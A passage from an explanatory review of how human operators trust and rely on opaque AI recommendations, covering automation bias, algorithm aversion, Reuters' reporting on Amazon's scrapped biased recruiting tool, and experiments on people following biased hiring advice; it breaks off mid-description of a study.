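# Trust in AI decisions when human operators cannot inspect the system's inner workings

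## Opacity, trust and reliance: the terms and how they are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise on many decisions that people still formally make. A recruiter receives a ranked list of applicants, a doctor receives a probable diagnosis, a loan officer receives a credit score, and each chooses whether to act on it. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and makes the choice. The judged person is the applicant, patient or borrower whom the decision concerns.

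Operators can often see a system's inputs and outputs but little of what happens in between. This raises two questions that are easily confused: whether operators follow advice more or less readily when they cannot see how the system produced it, and whether they follow it well, accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An operator who accepts every recommendation, for example, follows the system readily but not well, because they never reject a wrong one.

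### What an operator cannot see

Opacity is the condition in which a given person cannot see or understand how a system turns inputs into outputs. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three causes. A company or state may deliberately keep the workings secret. The person looking at them may lack the technical training to understand them. Or the workings may be hard to understand because of the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run. Programmers write the learning procedure, which then sets the model's internal numbers from data. There may be billions of these numbers, and few of them correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. An expert with complete access can look up every number and still be unable to explain why the model scored one applicant higher than another.

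Credit scoring, one of Burrell's examples, shows how a system can be opaque for different reasons. Suppose a vendor sells a bank a score that adds up points for income, years in a job and missed payments. The vendor's staff can read the points table, but the loan officer sees only a total. Secrecy makes this system opaque to the loan officer, and publishing the table would solve the problem. If the vendor publishes a statistical formula instead, the bank's analysts may understand it, but the loan officer may not. If the vendor then switches to a large neural network, publication helps little, because even the vendor's own engineers cannot follow the computation. Calling a system a "black box" therefore leaves out who cannot understand it and why.

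Developers commonly respond to the third kind of opacity in one of two ways. They can build an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can read how each input affects the output. Or they can keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that is produced afterwards and may not match what the system computed. Neither guarantees that the operator can judge the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small decision tree, which is a short chain of yes/no questions. A layperson can follow every branch of a tree built for an expert task without knowing whether a competent specialist would ask those questions. Reading a model is useful to someone who already has a view of what good reasoning in that field looks like.

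### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from research done on automation in cockpits, ships and factories well before machine learning was widespread. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

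Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust can also be described as a willingness to depend on a system despite the risk that it fails. Reliance is behaviour, in this case acting on the system's recommendation. Lee and See connect the two through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because the workload leaves no alternative. Self-confidence also matters, since people who think they can do the job themselves have less use for an aid, even one they consider good. A trust questionnaire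 and a log of people's actions are therefore each weak evidence of what the other measures.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and people can trust a system that lacks it. Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy with respect to a stated "contract", such as giving correct diagnoses or not discriminating by race, if it is able to keep that contract. They call a person's trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to change how well the model keeps the contract and see whether the trust changes too. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because its interface looks polished. The doctor may well be right, since expensive projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But if the developers quietly made the model worse and left the interface alone, the doctor would trust it just as much. The doctor's trust is therefore unwarranted, even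 while the tool works well.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust in a model: its reasoning process and its behaviour. They compare this to a patient, who might believe a doctor because the doctor cites respectable studies or because the doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses. Lee and See similarly argue that operators can base trust on performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) or purpose (why its designers built it). Opacity mainly removes process as a basis for trust. An operator who can't follow any of the computation can still know that the system has been right in 950 of the last 1,000 cases, and on either account that can be a sound reason to trust it.

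But a track record supports trust in future cases only insofar as they resemble the past ones, and the people who assembled the test cases may have got them wrong or chosen them badly. If a model depends on a quirk of one hospital's records, someone who could read the model might spot this, while someone with only the track record would find out when the tool moved to another hospital. That seems to be the strongest general argument for being able to inspect a model, but it leaves open whether operators make use of what they are shown.

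Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is. Lee and See call the mismatches overtrust and distrust. They also add two refinements, which later writers have tended to drop but which matter because an operator decides one case at a time. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is low if a system goes from poor to excellent and the operator's trust barely changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or just to the system as a whole. A radiologist who trusts a tool on clear images and doubts it on blurred ones has more specific trust than one who trusts it "about 80%".

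### Following too much, and following too little

Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Three named tendencies recur in the literature on both. None of the original experiments on these tendencies focused on opacity.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in airline-type cockpits in *Automation Bias*, and Skitka tested it against a control group in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to 100 events, all visible on gauges or a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. The aid did not announce six of the events, and the students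 who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for those without it. On six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

The NASA report's figures show that the aid still improved performance overall. Over all 100 events, the group with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for the group without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which apparently describes the same experiment, reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it. By the NASA figures, that is true of the events the aid missed. The experiment also shows how much trust and reliance can differ. The aid was right about 94% of the time, and although the students who had it put the figure at about 82%, they still made errors by following it. They could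 have avoided those errors without seeing inside the aid, because the correct answer was on the same screen.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. In the first study in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. The model was more accurate, with an average error of about 22 percentile points, compared with about 27 for participants. Yet those who had watched it were less likely to choose it and had less confidence in it, rating their confidence at about 2.5 to 2.6 on a five-point scale,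 compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among those who had not. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts did not fall significantly after they saw themselves err. The groups differed in whether they had seen the model make mistakes, but all knew equally little about its formula, so a difference in opacity can't explain the result.

Algorithm appreciation is the opposite finding, that people give more weight to advice when they believe it came from an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the same advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and could then revise their guesses. Half read that the advice came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), the average was 0.30 for advice attributed to people and 0.45 for advice attributed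 to an algorithm. The algorithm was an average of earlier guesses. The researchers understood it completely, so it was a black box only to the participants, who knew almost nothing about it.

The last two findings are more compatible than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' groups that had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. People may well favour an algorithm they know nothing about, then become less favourable once they see it fail. The findings also involve different comparisons, and people who reject an algorithm in favour of their own judgement may do so more from confidence in themselves than from doubt about machines.

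### One hundred cases

Whether an operator follows an AI system's advice too much or too little depends on the individual case. For example, a system might give yes/no advice on 100 cases and be right in 80. The operator accepts or rejects each recommendation, and because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer.

| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Final decisions correct |
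|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Ana | 76 | 16 | 92 | 80 |
| Ben | 76 | 8 | 84 | 88 |
| Chloe | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |

Ana rejects four wrong recommendations and four right ones, so she finishes with 80 correct decisions, the same number as if she had accepted every recommendation. Ben also rejects four right recommendations, but he catches 12 of the 20 errors and finishes with 88. Chloe has heard that the system is right 80% of the time and accepts a random 80% of its recommendations. Her acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but on average she catches four errors, rejects 16 right recommendations and finishes with 68 correct decisions, 12 fewer than if she had accepted them all.

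More generally, let *p* be the system's accuracy, *a* the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts and *b* the share of wrong ones. The operator's final accuracy is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). Operators do better than they would by accepting every recommendation only if they catch more errors than they discard right answers. This gets harder as systems become more accurate. If a system is right in 95 of 100 cases, an operator who rejects just 5% of its right recommendations loses between four and five correct decisions, and has to catch nearly all five errors to break even. Improving on the system is harder still when there are more than two possible answers, because an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation may then choose another wrong answer.

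Chloe's belief about the system is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help her decide which recommendations to accept. An operator who knows only that the system is right 80% of the time can do no better than accept every recommendation and match that rate. Doing better requires a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Jacovi and colleagues make the same point about trust. They imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right only half the time, but an explanation reveals that it is correct more often for some groups of borrowers than for others. The model is no more accurate than before, but a user who knows this pattern can anticipate when to believe it. On this view, trusting a model's correctness means having access to whatever distinguishes its correct cases from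 its incorrect ones.

Operators can get that information by looking inside the system, from their own expertise, from a second piece of evidence such as the students' gauges, or from a confidence figure attached to each output. Opacity hurts case-by-case judgement to the extent that looking inside would have revealed something about the particular recommendation that the operator can't learn from the other sources.

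### What researchers count

The table also shows how much the results depend on the choice of measure. Measuring only how often operators agreed with the system would rank Ana above Ben. If researchers recorded only final accuracy, they could not distinguish Ana from someone who never looked at the cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, excluding those that reported only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind. Even among these 22, the most common measure was the accuracy of the final decision, used in 16 studies. Thirteen measured overreliance separately and eight measured underreliance.

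Counting both kinds of error doesn't show whether the advice changed a decision. Of the 76 right recommendations that Ben accepted, he might have reached the same answer unaided in 70, in which case the advice changed only six decisions. To tell influence from coincidence, 20 of the 22 studies had people decide first, see the advice, and then decide again. Researchers can then look only at the disagreements and count how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to the system's right one, and how often people who began with a right answer kept it despite bad advice. The drawback is that in a clinic or a bank, the recommendation may be on the screen before the operator has formed a view. Trust questionnaires don't show whether the advice changed a decision either. Raees and Papangelis note that people can report high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, whether or not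 they can tell its good advice from its bad. Jacovi and colleagues argue that when the task is trivial and nothing is at stake, asking people whether they trust the model doesn't measure trust, because there is no risk to accept.

Benk and Sokol (2026) make a sharper criticism in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They write that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way and have linked both to how often people agree with the system and follow it. A typical experiment varies how good the system is and checks whether reliance changes with it. Chloe would pass that test. If the system's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, she lowers her acceptance rate from 80% to 60%, which looks like excellent calibration. But her final accuracy is then 52%, when always following the system would have given her 60%.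 The criticism therefore applies strongly to any study that infers good case-by-case judgement from reliance that rises and falls with the system's quality, and much less to studies that count the two kinds of error separately.

Benk and Sokol also object that calibration presupposes a ground truth, a correct answer against which someone can score each recommendation. In their example, a hiker at a fork in the trail asks an AI tool for advice. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and in a storm the hiker slips on wet ground and is hurt. Distance was only part of what the hiker needed to consider. For many choices, nobody can say even afterwards what the right answer was. Hiring comes close to this, because anyone scoring a recruiting tool, such as the one Amazon developed and dropped, can check how the people it helped to select performed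 but has no such record for the applicants the company turned away.

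## Amazon's hiring tool: what Reuters reported and what it is cited for

Amazon's recruiting tool is a common example in writing on AI and trust. Most of what people say about it comes from one Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), published on 10 October 2018. Its account of the project comes from five anonymous sources familiar with it.

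### The project and its end

The team, based at Amazon's engineering hub in Edinburgh, began building the software in 2014 and grew to about a dozen people. They wanted it to review applicants' résumés and crawl the web for people worth recruiting. One source said Amazon wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the best five, whom the company would hire. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Some sources said the tool gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon.

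The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges, which the sources did not name. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, such as writing code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés. One source gave "executed" and "captured" as examples.

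Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to "women's" and the college names, but the sources said the models might still sort candidates in other ways that could discriminate. Problems with the underlying data also meant that the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results were almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. One source told Dastin that a much reduced version was still used for tasks such as removing duplicate profiles from databases. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

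A hiring score can be both nearly random and biased against women. If a model adds a large random error to everyone's score and then takes a star off anyone whose résumé contains "women's", its scores will be nearly useless for finding good engineers and will still be lower for women on average. Retellings often mention only the bias. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019), for example, write in *Explaining Explanations to Society* that Amazon disbanded the algorithm because its results were extremely biased. The omission matters because a company that drops a biased but accurate tool gives up something useful for the sake of fairness, whereas Amazon, according to its own insiders, gave up very little.

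Dastin gives no figure for how random the results were. Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, give an idea of what it might be for a different product, a widely used commercial hiring platform. They hid random parts of each candidate's profile, recorded how the platform's scores changed, and ranked candidates by their average rank across these trials. They then compared this ranking with the one from the platform's single score. On a scale from 0 (no candidates in common) to 1 (identical selections), the overlap was below 0.32 for 15 of 16 job advertisements. Some of this instability comes from the method, since hiding someone's last job ought to change their score, but the result still suggests that a ranked list can conceal a lot of arbitrariness.

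### Why removing a word can leave the bias in place

An invented example shows why the sources doubted that the edits were enough. Suppose a company has 1,000 old résumés, 800 from men and 200 from women, each with a recruiter's rating. The women are as good as the men, but the recruiters gave men 3.5 stars on average and women 2.5. Within each sex, the ratings were unrelated to the résumés' wording.

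An engineer builds a model that never receives an applicant's sex. Each term's weight is the average rating of the résumés that contain it minus the average rating of those that don't. A new applicant's score is the overall average of 3.30 stars plus the weight of each term on their résumé.

| Term | Men using it (of 800) | Women using it (of 200) | Average rating with the term | Average rating without it | Weight |
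|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "women's" | 0 | 100 | 2.50 | 3.39 | −0.89 |
| "softball" | 10 | 40 | 2.70 | 3.33 | −0.63 |
| "executed" | 400 | 20 | 3.45 | 3.19 | +0.26 |

None of these words is related to ability. Each gets its weight only because it is more common among one sex, which makes it a proxy, an input that stands in for a trait it is correlated with. A woman who captained the women's softball team scores 3.30 − 0.89 − 0.63 = 1.78. A man with the same skills who "executed" a project scores 3.56. The engineer then notices the penalty on "women's" and sets it to zero. The woman's score rises to 2.67 and the gap halves, from 1.78 stars to 0.89, but the remaining gap still comes entirely from the recruiters' lower ratings of women.

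Deleting "women's" and retraining the model can make the remaining proxies stronger. Many models fit their weights jointly, so terms that carry the same information split its effect between them. Suppose half of the 40 women who mention softball also write "women's". If the engineer fits those two weights together by least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, "softball" gets a weight of −0.37. If the engineer deletes "women's" and refits the model, "softball" gets −0.63, because it takes on part of the penalty that "women's" had carried. Amazon's team had some 50,000 terms in each of 500 models, which at one weight per term would have been 25 million weights to check.

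*Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* cites Amazon's tool to make the same point, that a hiring platform can still discriminate after removing gender and address from résumés because other details encode them. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* goes further and objects to treating gender as an attribute that can be isolated and removed. The first point is enough to explain the sources' doubts. It also means that removing gender can make the remaining discrimination harder to find, because an engineer must know or estimate which applicants are women to measure the whole gap between men and women.

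The invented model's bias is easy to miss, even though the whole model fits in a table that anyone can read. A reader might well take the bonus for "executed" as a sensible preference for people who finish things. Reading the weights would mainly help someone who already suspected "softball" and knew who tends to play it. Proxies are harder to find in a large opaque model, but the opacity doesn't create them.

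The example assumes that recruiters rated men higher on average, which Dastin's story does not establish. If they had given women and men the same average rating, every weight in the table would be zero, even with four men for every woman. So a mostly male set of résumés is not enough to teach this kind of model to mark women down. Either past judgements must also have favoured men, or the model must have scored applicants by how closely their résumés resembled a typical past one, so that anything unusual lowered their scores. Dastin reports that the models learned from résumés people had submitted, but does not say what the models were supposed to predict.

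Later writers' accounts of what the tool learned from are reasonable guesses, but Dastin's story confirms none of them. Two days after the story appeared, Goodman (2018) wrote in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that the software had learned from the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020) says that it learned from Amazon's own workforce and came to associate non-white people with a lack of success, though Dastin reports no finding about race. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* says that the tool learned from previous hiring decisions.

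The guesses matter because they call for different fixes. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) blames unequal hiring rates and then asks why the rates differed. Past hiring decisions may have been a poor measure of how good people were, in which case the company needs a better measure. Or the wider world may have discouraged women from technical work, so that fewer suitable women applied. Even a perfect measure of quality would then reproduce the imbalance.

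### What recruiters did with the rankings

The evidence on whether recruiters relied on the tool consists of two statements. Dastin's sources said Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin notes that the company did not elaborate and did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

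Both statements could be true if "evaluate" means formally assessing an applicant. A recruiter might take some names from the tool's list and then judge each person from scratch. The tool would still have had some influence, because the recruiter would have given less attention, or none, to people further down the list. Neither side said enough to show how much influence the tool had, if any.

An earlier version of the story, which survives as TRT World's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, does not include Amazon's denial, so anyone who relied on it had no denial to report. In that version, Amazon declined to comment on the tool and said only that it was committed to diversity and equality.

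That may explain some of the more confident retellings. Privacy International writes that Amazon used the tool from 2014 to early 2017 to review résumés and select candidates. Dastin reported that the team started building the software in 2014, and even his anonymous sources described more limited use. Nair and colleagues, in a paper on trustworthy hiring tools, call it the prime example of bias in practice and describe it as "used by Amazon". *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* is more careful. It reports Amazon's denial and then assumes, for the sake of argument, that a company had deployed the tool in the EU.

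The dates also vary between sources. That paper describes the tool as still under development in 2017, though the team had gone by then. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) says Amazon discontinued it in 2018, the year of the news story, and Goodman says the project ended just a year after it began. These errors do little harm to the arguments around them. The claim about the tool's use matters more, because it presents an experiment whose influence is disputed as a documented case of people acting on biased advice.

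Dastin gives no figures for how many of the tool's recommendations, right or wrong, the recruiters accepted. The story also does not identify an applicant whom Amazon turned down because of the tool, or include what the recruiters thought of it. The only person in it who discusses trusting AI is John Jersin, a LinkedIn vice president, who said that no AI system of the time should make a hiring decision on its own.

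The story is therefore a poor source for claims about users' trust. Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems*, cite it, along with several other works, for the claim that failed AI systems can have catastrophic consequences such as discrimination. They then say that the potential negative consequences of AI have led to a lack of trust among users. Dastin's story reports no measurements of trust, though the claim may be true, and reading about Amazon may have put some people off hiring tools. Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiment is much better evidence about trust.

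### Who found the fault, and who knew about it

Amazon's own machine-learning specialists had found the bias by 2015, and Reuters made it public about three years later. Several papers conflate these two events, in opposite ways.

A Reuters reporter revealed the tool's problems, and Amazon declined to discuss them with the reporter. Some sources nevertheless credit Amazon with the disclosure. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) write in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment on people choosing job applicants with a biased recommender, that Amazon reported the discrimination in 2018. *Ethics and bias in emotional AI* says Amazon revealed that it had dropped the system.

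Others give outsiders too much credit, since Amazon found the bias itself. Costa and colleagues write that the bias came to light only because third parties made a concerted effort to publicise it. That is probably right if it means that the public would not otherwise have known, though Reuters depended on five insiders who were willing to talk. Costa and colleagues discuss the case alongside Joy Buolamwini's work, in which an outsider tested commercial facial recognition software and found that it did worse on darker-skinned faces. Her work is a reason to let researchers test companies' systems, whereas the Amazon case is a reason to make companies disclose faults they have already found.

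Dastin doesn't say how the specialists found the bias. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, write in a footnote that Amazon realised it upon testing, and they may be right. The specialists could have compared men's and women's average scores, or changed one word in an otherwise identical résumé. They could also have read the model's weights, or a recruiter might have complained about a run of all-male lists.

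The detail in the story suggests that somebody at Amazon could trace scores to particular terms. The sources named a word and two verbs, they knew that the tool marked down two specific colleges, and the engineers could neutralise chosen terms. This would be surprising if the people who built the models had not understood them at all, although the team could have learned much of it by varying the inputs and watching the outputs.

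The case therefore fits awkwardly under the heading "The risk of opaque models", where Gilpin and colleagues discuss it. Their paper concerns deep neural networks, and Dastin does not say what type of model Amazon built. They describe a problem with the training data and use it to argue that people need better explanations of what models do. Their other example supports that argument better. A classifier identified breast cancer very accurately from scans, but it had learned to rely on the resolution of the scanner's camera. Amazon's tool was visibly recommending the wrong people, but the classifier's results gave no sign of trouble, so someone would have needed to learn what it was relying on to find the problem.

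Privacy International likewise presents the case as an example of AI's transparency problems. The only remark about interpretability in Dastin's story comes from Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who said of the field in general that making algorithms fair, interpretable and explainable was still quite far off. The story comes closest to saying that the tool was opaque to its makers when it reports the sources' worry that the edited models might find new ways to discriminate. But engineers could have the same worry about a model small enough to read.

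The case for treating the tool as an example of secrecy is stronger. Cofone and Strandburg open with Amazon to introduce deliberate opacity, then argue about when the law should require disclosure. Amazon did keep the project quiet, and Dastin's headline calls the tool secret. But the story does not report that Amazon hid the tool's workings from its recruiters or cited trade secrecy to refuse a request to examine it. Companies keep most unfinished products to themselves. The secrecy becomes troubling if recruiters consulted the rankings, because a tool that applicants could not have known about may then have affected their chances.

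### What a recruiter could have noticed

A recruiter could have spotted unqualified recommendations more easily than a penalty for "women's". A single résumé can show that a recommended person can't do the job, which gives the recruiter reason to doubt the tool. The penalty is harder to see because it affects who is left off the list, and everyone on the list may look like a reasonable suggestion. With the engine that one source described, the recruiter would see five names out of 100, and most of the evidence of bias would be among the other 95.

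This limits how much an operator can achieve by being diligent. A recruiter who carefully checks each recommended résumé has no equivalent of the gauges in Skitka's flight task, because finding this kind of bias requires comparing all the applicants. Explaining each score might not help much either. A recruiter told that a man earned five stars partly for using the words "executed" and "captured" would probably see nothing wrong.

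Someone with every applicant's score and sex could find the gap without understanding the model. Amazon's specialists could presumably make that comparison or a similar one, which seems a likelier reason for their success than special insight into how the models worked. The executives also lost hope because of what the tool produced. In Lee and See's terms, they withdrew their trust because of its performance, and nothing in the story suggests that a clearer view of its process would have changed their minds.

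Applicants were in the worst position to detect a fault in the tool. Goodman points out that lawsuits over failures to hire are very rare, because someone who never got an interview can hardly identify the policy that led to the rejection. In Dastin's story, Goodman and other critics add that candidates might never know an employer was using such software. Goodman proposes that regulators examine applicant pools and hiring outcomes as well as the software itself. For a fault like Amazon's, regulators would do better to start with the applicant pools and outcomes, because they could compare how men and women fared without first having to explain the tool's scores.

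## Choosing job candidates with a biased recommender

Dastin's report on Amazon does not show how far recruiters will follow a biased ranking. Wilson and colleagues tested this by giving people biased hiring advice and recording whom they chose. They cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Some applicants may never reach a human reviewer. The US lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, concerns software alleged to have screened people out. But for most applicants, a reviewer could in principle catch the software's bias.

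### Three picks from five résumés

The 528 participants lived in the United States and signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three applicants to interview. Eight of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and eight were low paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

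The five applicants were fictional men. Two were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Their names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled their race. Other people had rated these four men's work histories about equally good. The fifth man was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant picked him. Any choice of three from the other four had a two-to-one racial majority.

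Each participant worked through four scenarios, the first without advice. In the other three, a green check marked the applicants the AI recommended and a red cross marked the rest. The researchers set these marks themselves, without a working AI. Neutral advice recommended one white man and one man from the other group. Severely biased advice recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. For moderately biased advice, the researchers copied or reversed the rates at which three real language models had favoured white applicants. They removed scenarios with the unqualified man and others affected by an error in the advice, which left 1,526 scenarios.

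The table gives their estimates of how often participants picked two white men and one other.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately biased towards white men | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only white men recommended | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group recommended | 9% | 14% |

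Participants chose about equally between the groups when they had no advice or neutral advice, with no statistically significant difference between those two conditions. With severely biased advice on well-paid jobs, they favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. With moderately biased advice, their choices were about as biased as the advice. A few of the comparisons between moderate bias and no or neutral advice were not statistically significant, but severe bias made a clear difference in every case.

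The 90% figure is the share of choices for well-paid jobs that had a white majority when the system recommended only white men, not the share of recommendations that people accepted. About 49% of choices would have had a white majority anyway, so the recommendations changed the majority in roughly 41 of every 100 choices, which is still a very large effect. The title of TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* also misdescribes the participants, who were not necessarily recruiters. Their most common answer about experience of hiring or managing staff, given by 39%, was "a small amount".

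### Why following the advice was easy

The instructions told participants that they might see additional information about why the AI had made a prediction, but the paper describes only the checks and crosses. No group, therefore, saw how the recommender worked. The results show that people deferred to biased advice, but not whether they would have deferred less if they had seen the reasons for it.

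In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) interpret the results as a threat to people's ability to make their own decisions, free from hidden influence. This interpretation has some merit, because a participant who would never knowingly favour white men could do so by following the checks, without learning that race had determined them.

But following the checks was also fairly sensible. The four qualified men were about equally good, and the participant had to leave one out. Suppose a participant scores all four at 80 out of 100 and adds one point for a green check. Both recommended men then always come out ahead, even though the participant has very little faith in the AI. The experiment shows how often people follow advice when candidates are nearly tied, not how often they follow it against their own judgement. Participants also risked nothing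 by following it, since there was no better candidate to miss and their pay did not depend on whom they picked.

The bias was also hard to recognise from a single list. A tool that recommended two of the four qualified men at random would pick both white men one time in six, and each participant saw only one severely biased scenario. The University of Washington, where three of the four authors work, suggests that even if people could recognise the bias, they were not aware enough of it to counteract it. But the questionnaire had no question about whether participants had noticed any bias, and some of those who departed from the advice may simply have ignored the checks.

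Participants rated the advice afterwards, but their ratings did not reliably show whether they had followed it. Among those who rated its quality as poor, advice recommending only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs still cut the estimated chance of a white majority by 44.6 percentage points compared with no advice. Those who said the advice was unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3 points when it contradicted them. These results suggest that people can follow a recommender even when they say they distrust it, but they come from an exploratory analysis, and only 8% of participants, about 40 people spread across several conditions, rated the advice poor.

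A result about training needs more caution. Participants also took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. Some took it before choosing applicants and others afterwards. Taking it first shifted choices by about 13% away from the stereotypes, with people choosing Black and Hispanic applicants more often for well-paid jobs, for example. The University of Washington describes this as a 13% drop in bias and suggests that companies might use such tests in training.

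The paper's statistics support a weaker claim. Task order had an overall effect that depended on the job's status, but no follow-up comparison between individual groups was significant. This effect did not differ significantly between kinds of advice, so there is little evidence that the test helped people resist the AI in particular. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices either.

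### Professionals choosing between unequal candidates

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) asked 694 French professionals who screen job applications to compare two résumés for a human resources manager post. One résumé fitted the job description, and the other was weaker in experience, education, languages and management skills. Some participants received no advice, while others received a right or wrong recommendation from either a recruitment expert or an algorithm.

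Without advice, 35.8% of participants ranked the weaker candidate first. This rose to 55.4% when the algorithm wrongly recommended that candidate, compared with 40% when the human expert made the same mistake. Yet participants rated the algorithm's advice as less trustworthy than the expert's, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. Correct advice from the algorithm did not significantly change the gap between participants' scores for the two résumés.

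So professionals defer too, even when the candidates aren't tied. Experience did not seem to protect them. In an exploratory analysis, the more experienced recruiters were, if anything, more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice. However, over a third of these professionals preferred the supposedly weaker résumé without any prompting, so the gap between the candidates can't have looked very large to them. The expert's advice also came as excerpts from a phone conversation, while the algorithm ranked candidates by how well they matched the job, which may account for some of the difference between the two sources.

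Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that participants may have assumed the algorithm had detected something they had missed. If so, opacity could increase reliance, because people who can't see the reasons for a recommendation can imagine good ones. Their experiment did not test this.

Telling people that a recommender may discriminate is a more direct remedy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the hiring version, participants chose one person from each pair of real people who had earlier spent five minutes doing sums, and earned more if the person they hired had done more sums. In the banking version, they chose whom to lend to and earned more if the borrower paid back more.

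Some participants had no AI advice. Others had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned participants using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed how much importance the model gave each characteristic, and the screen marked each applicant's gender with pluses or minuses beside the overall grade.

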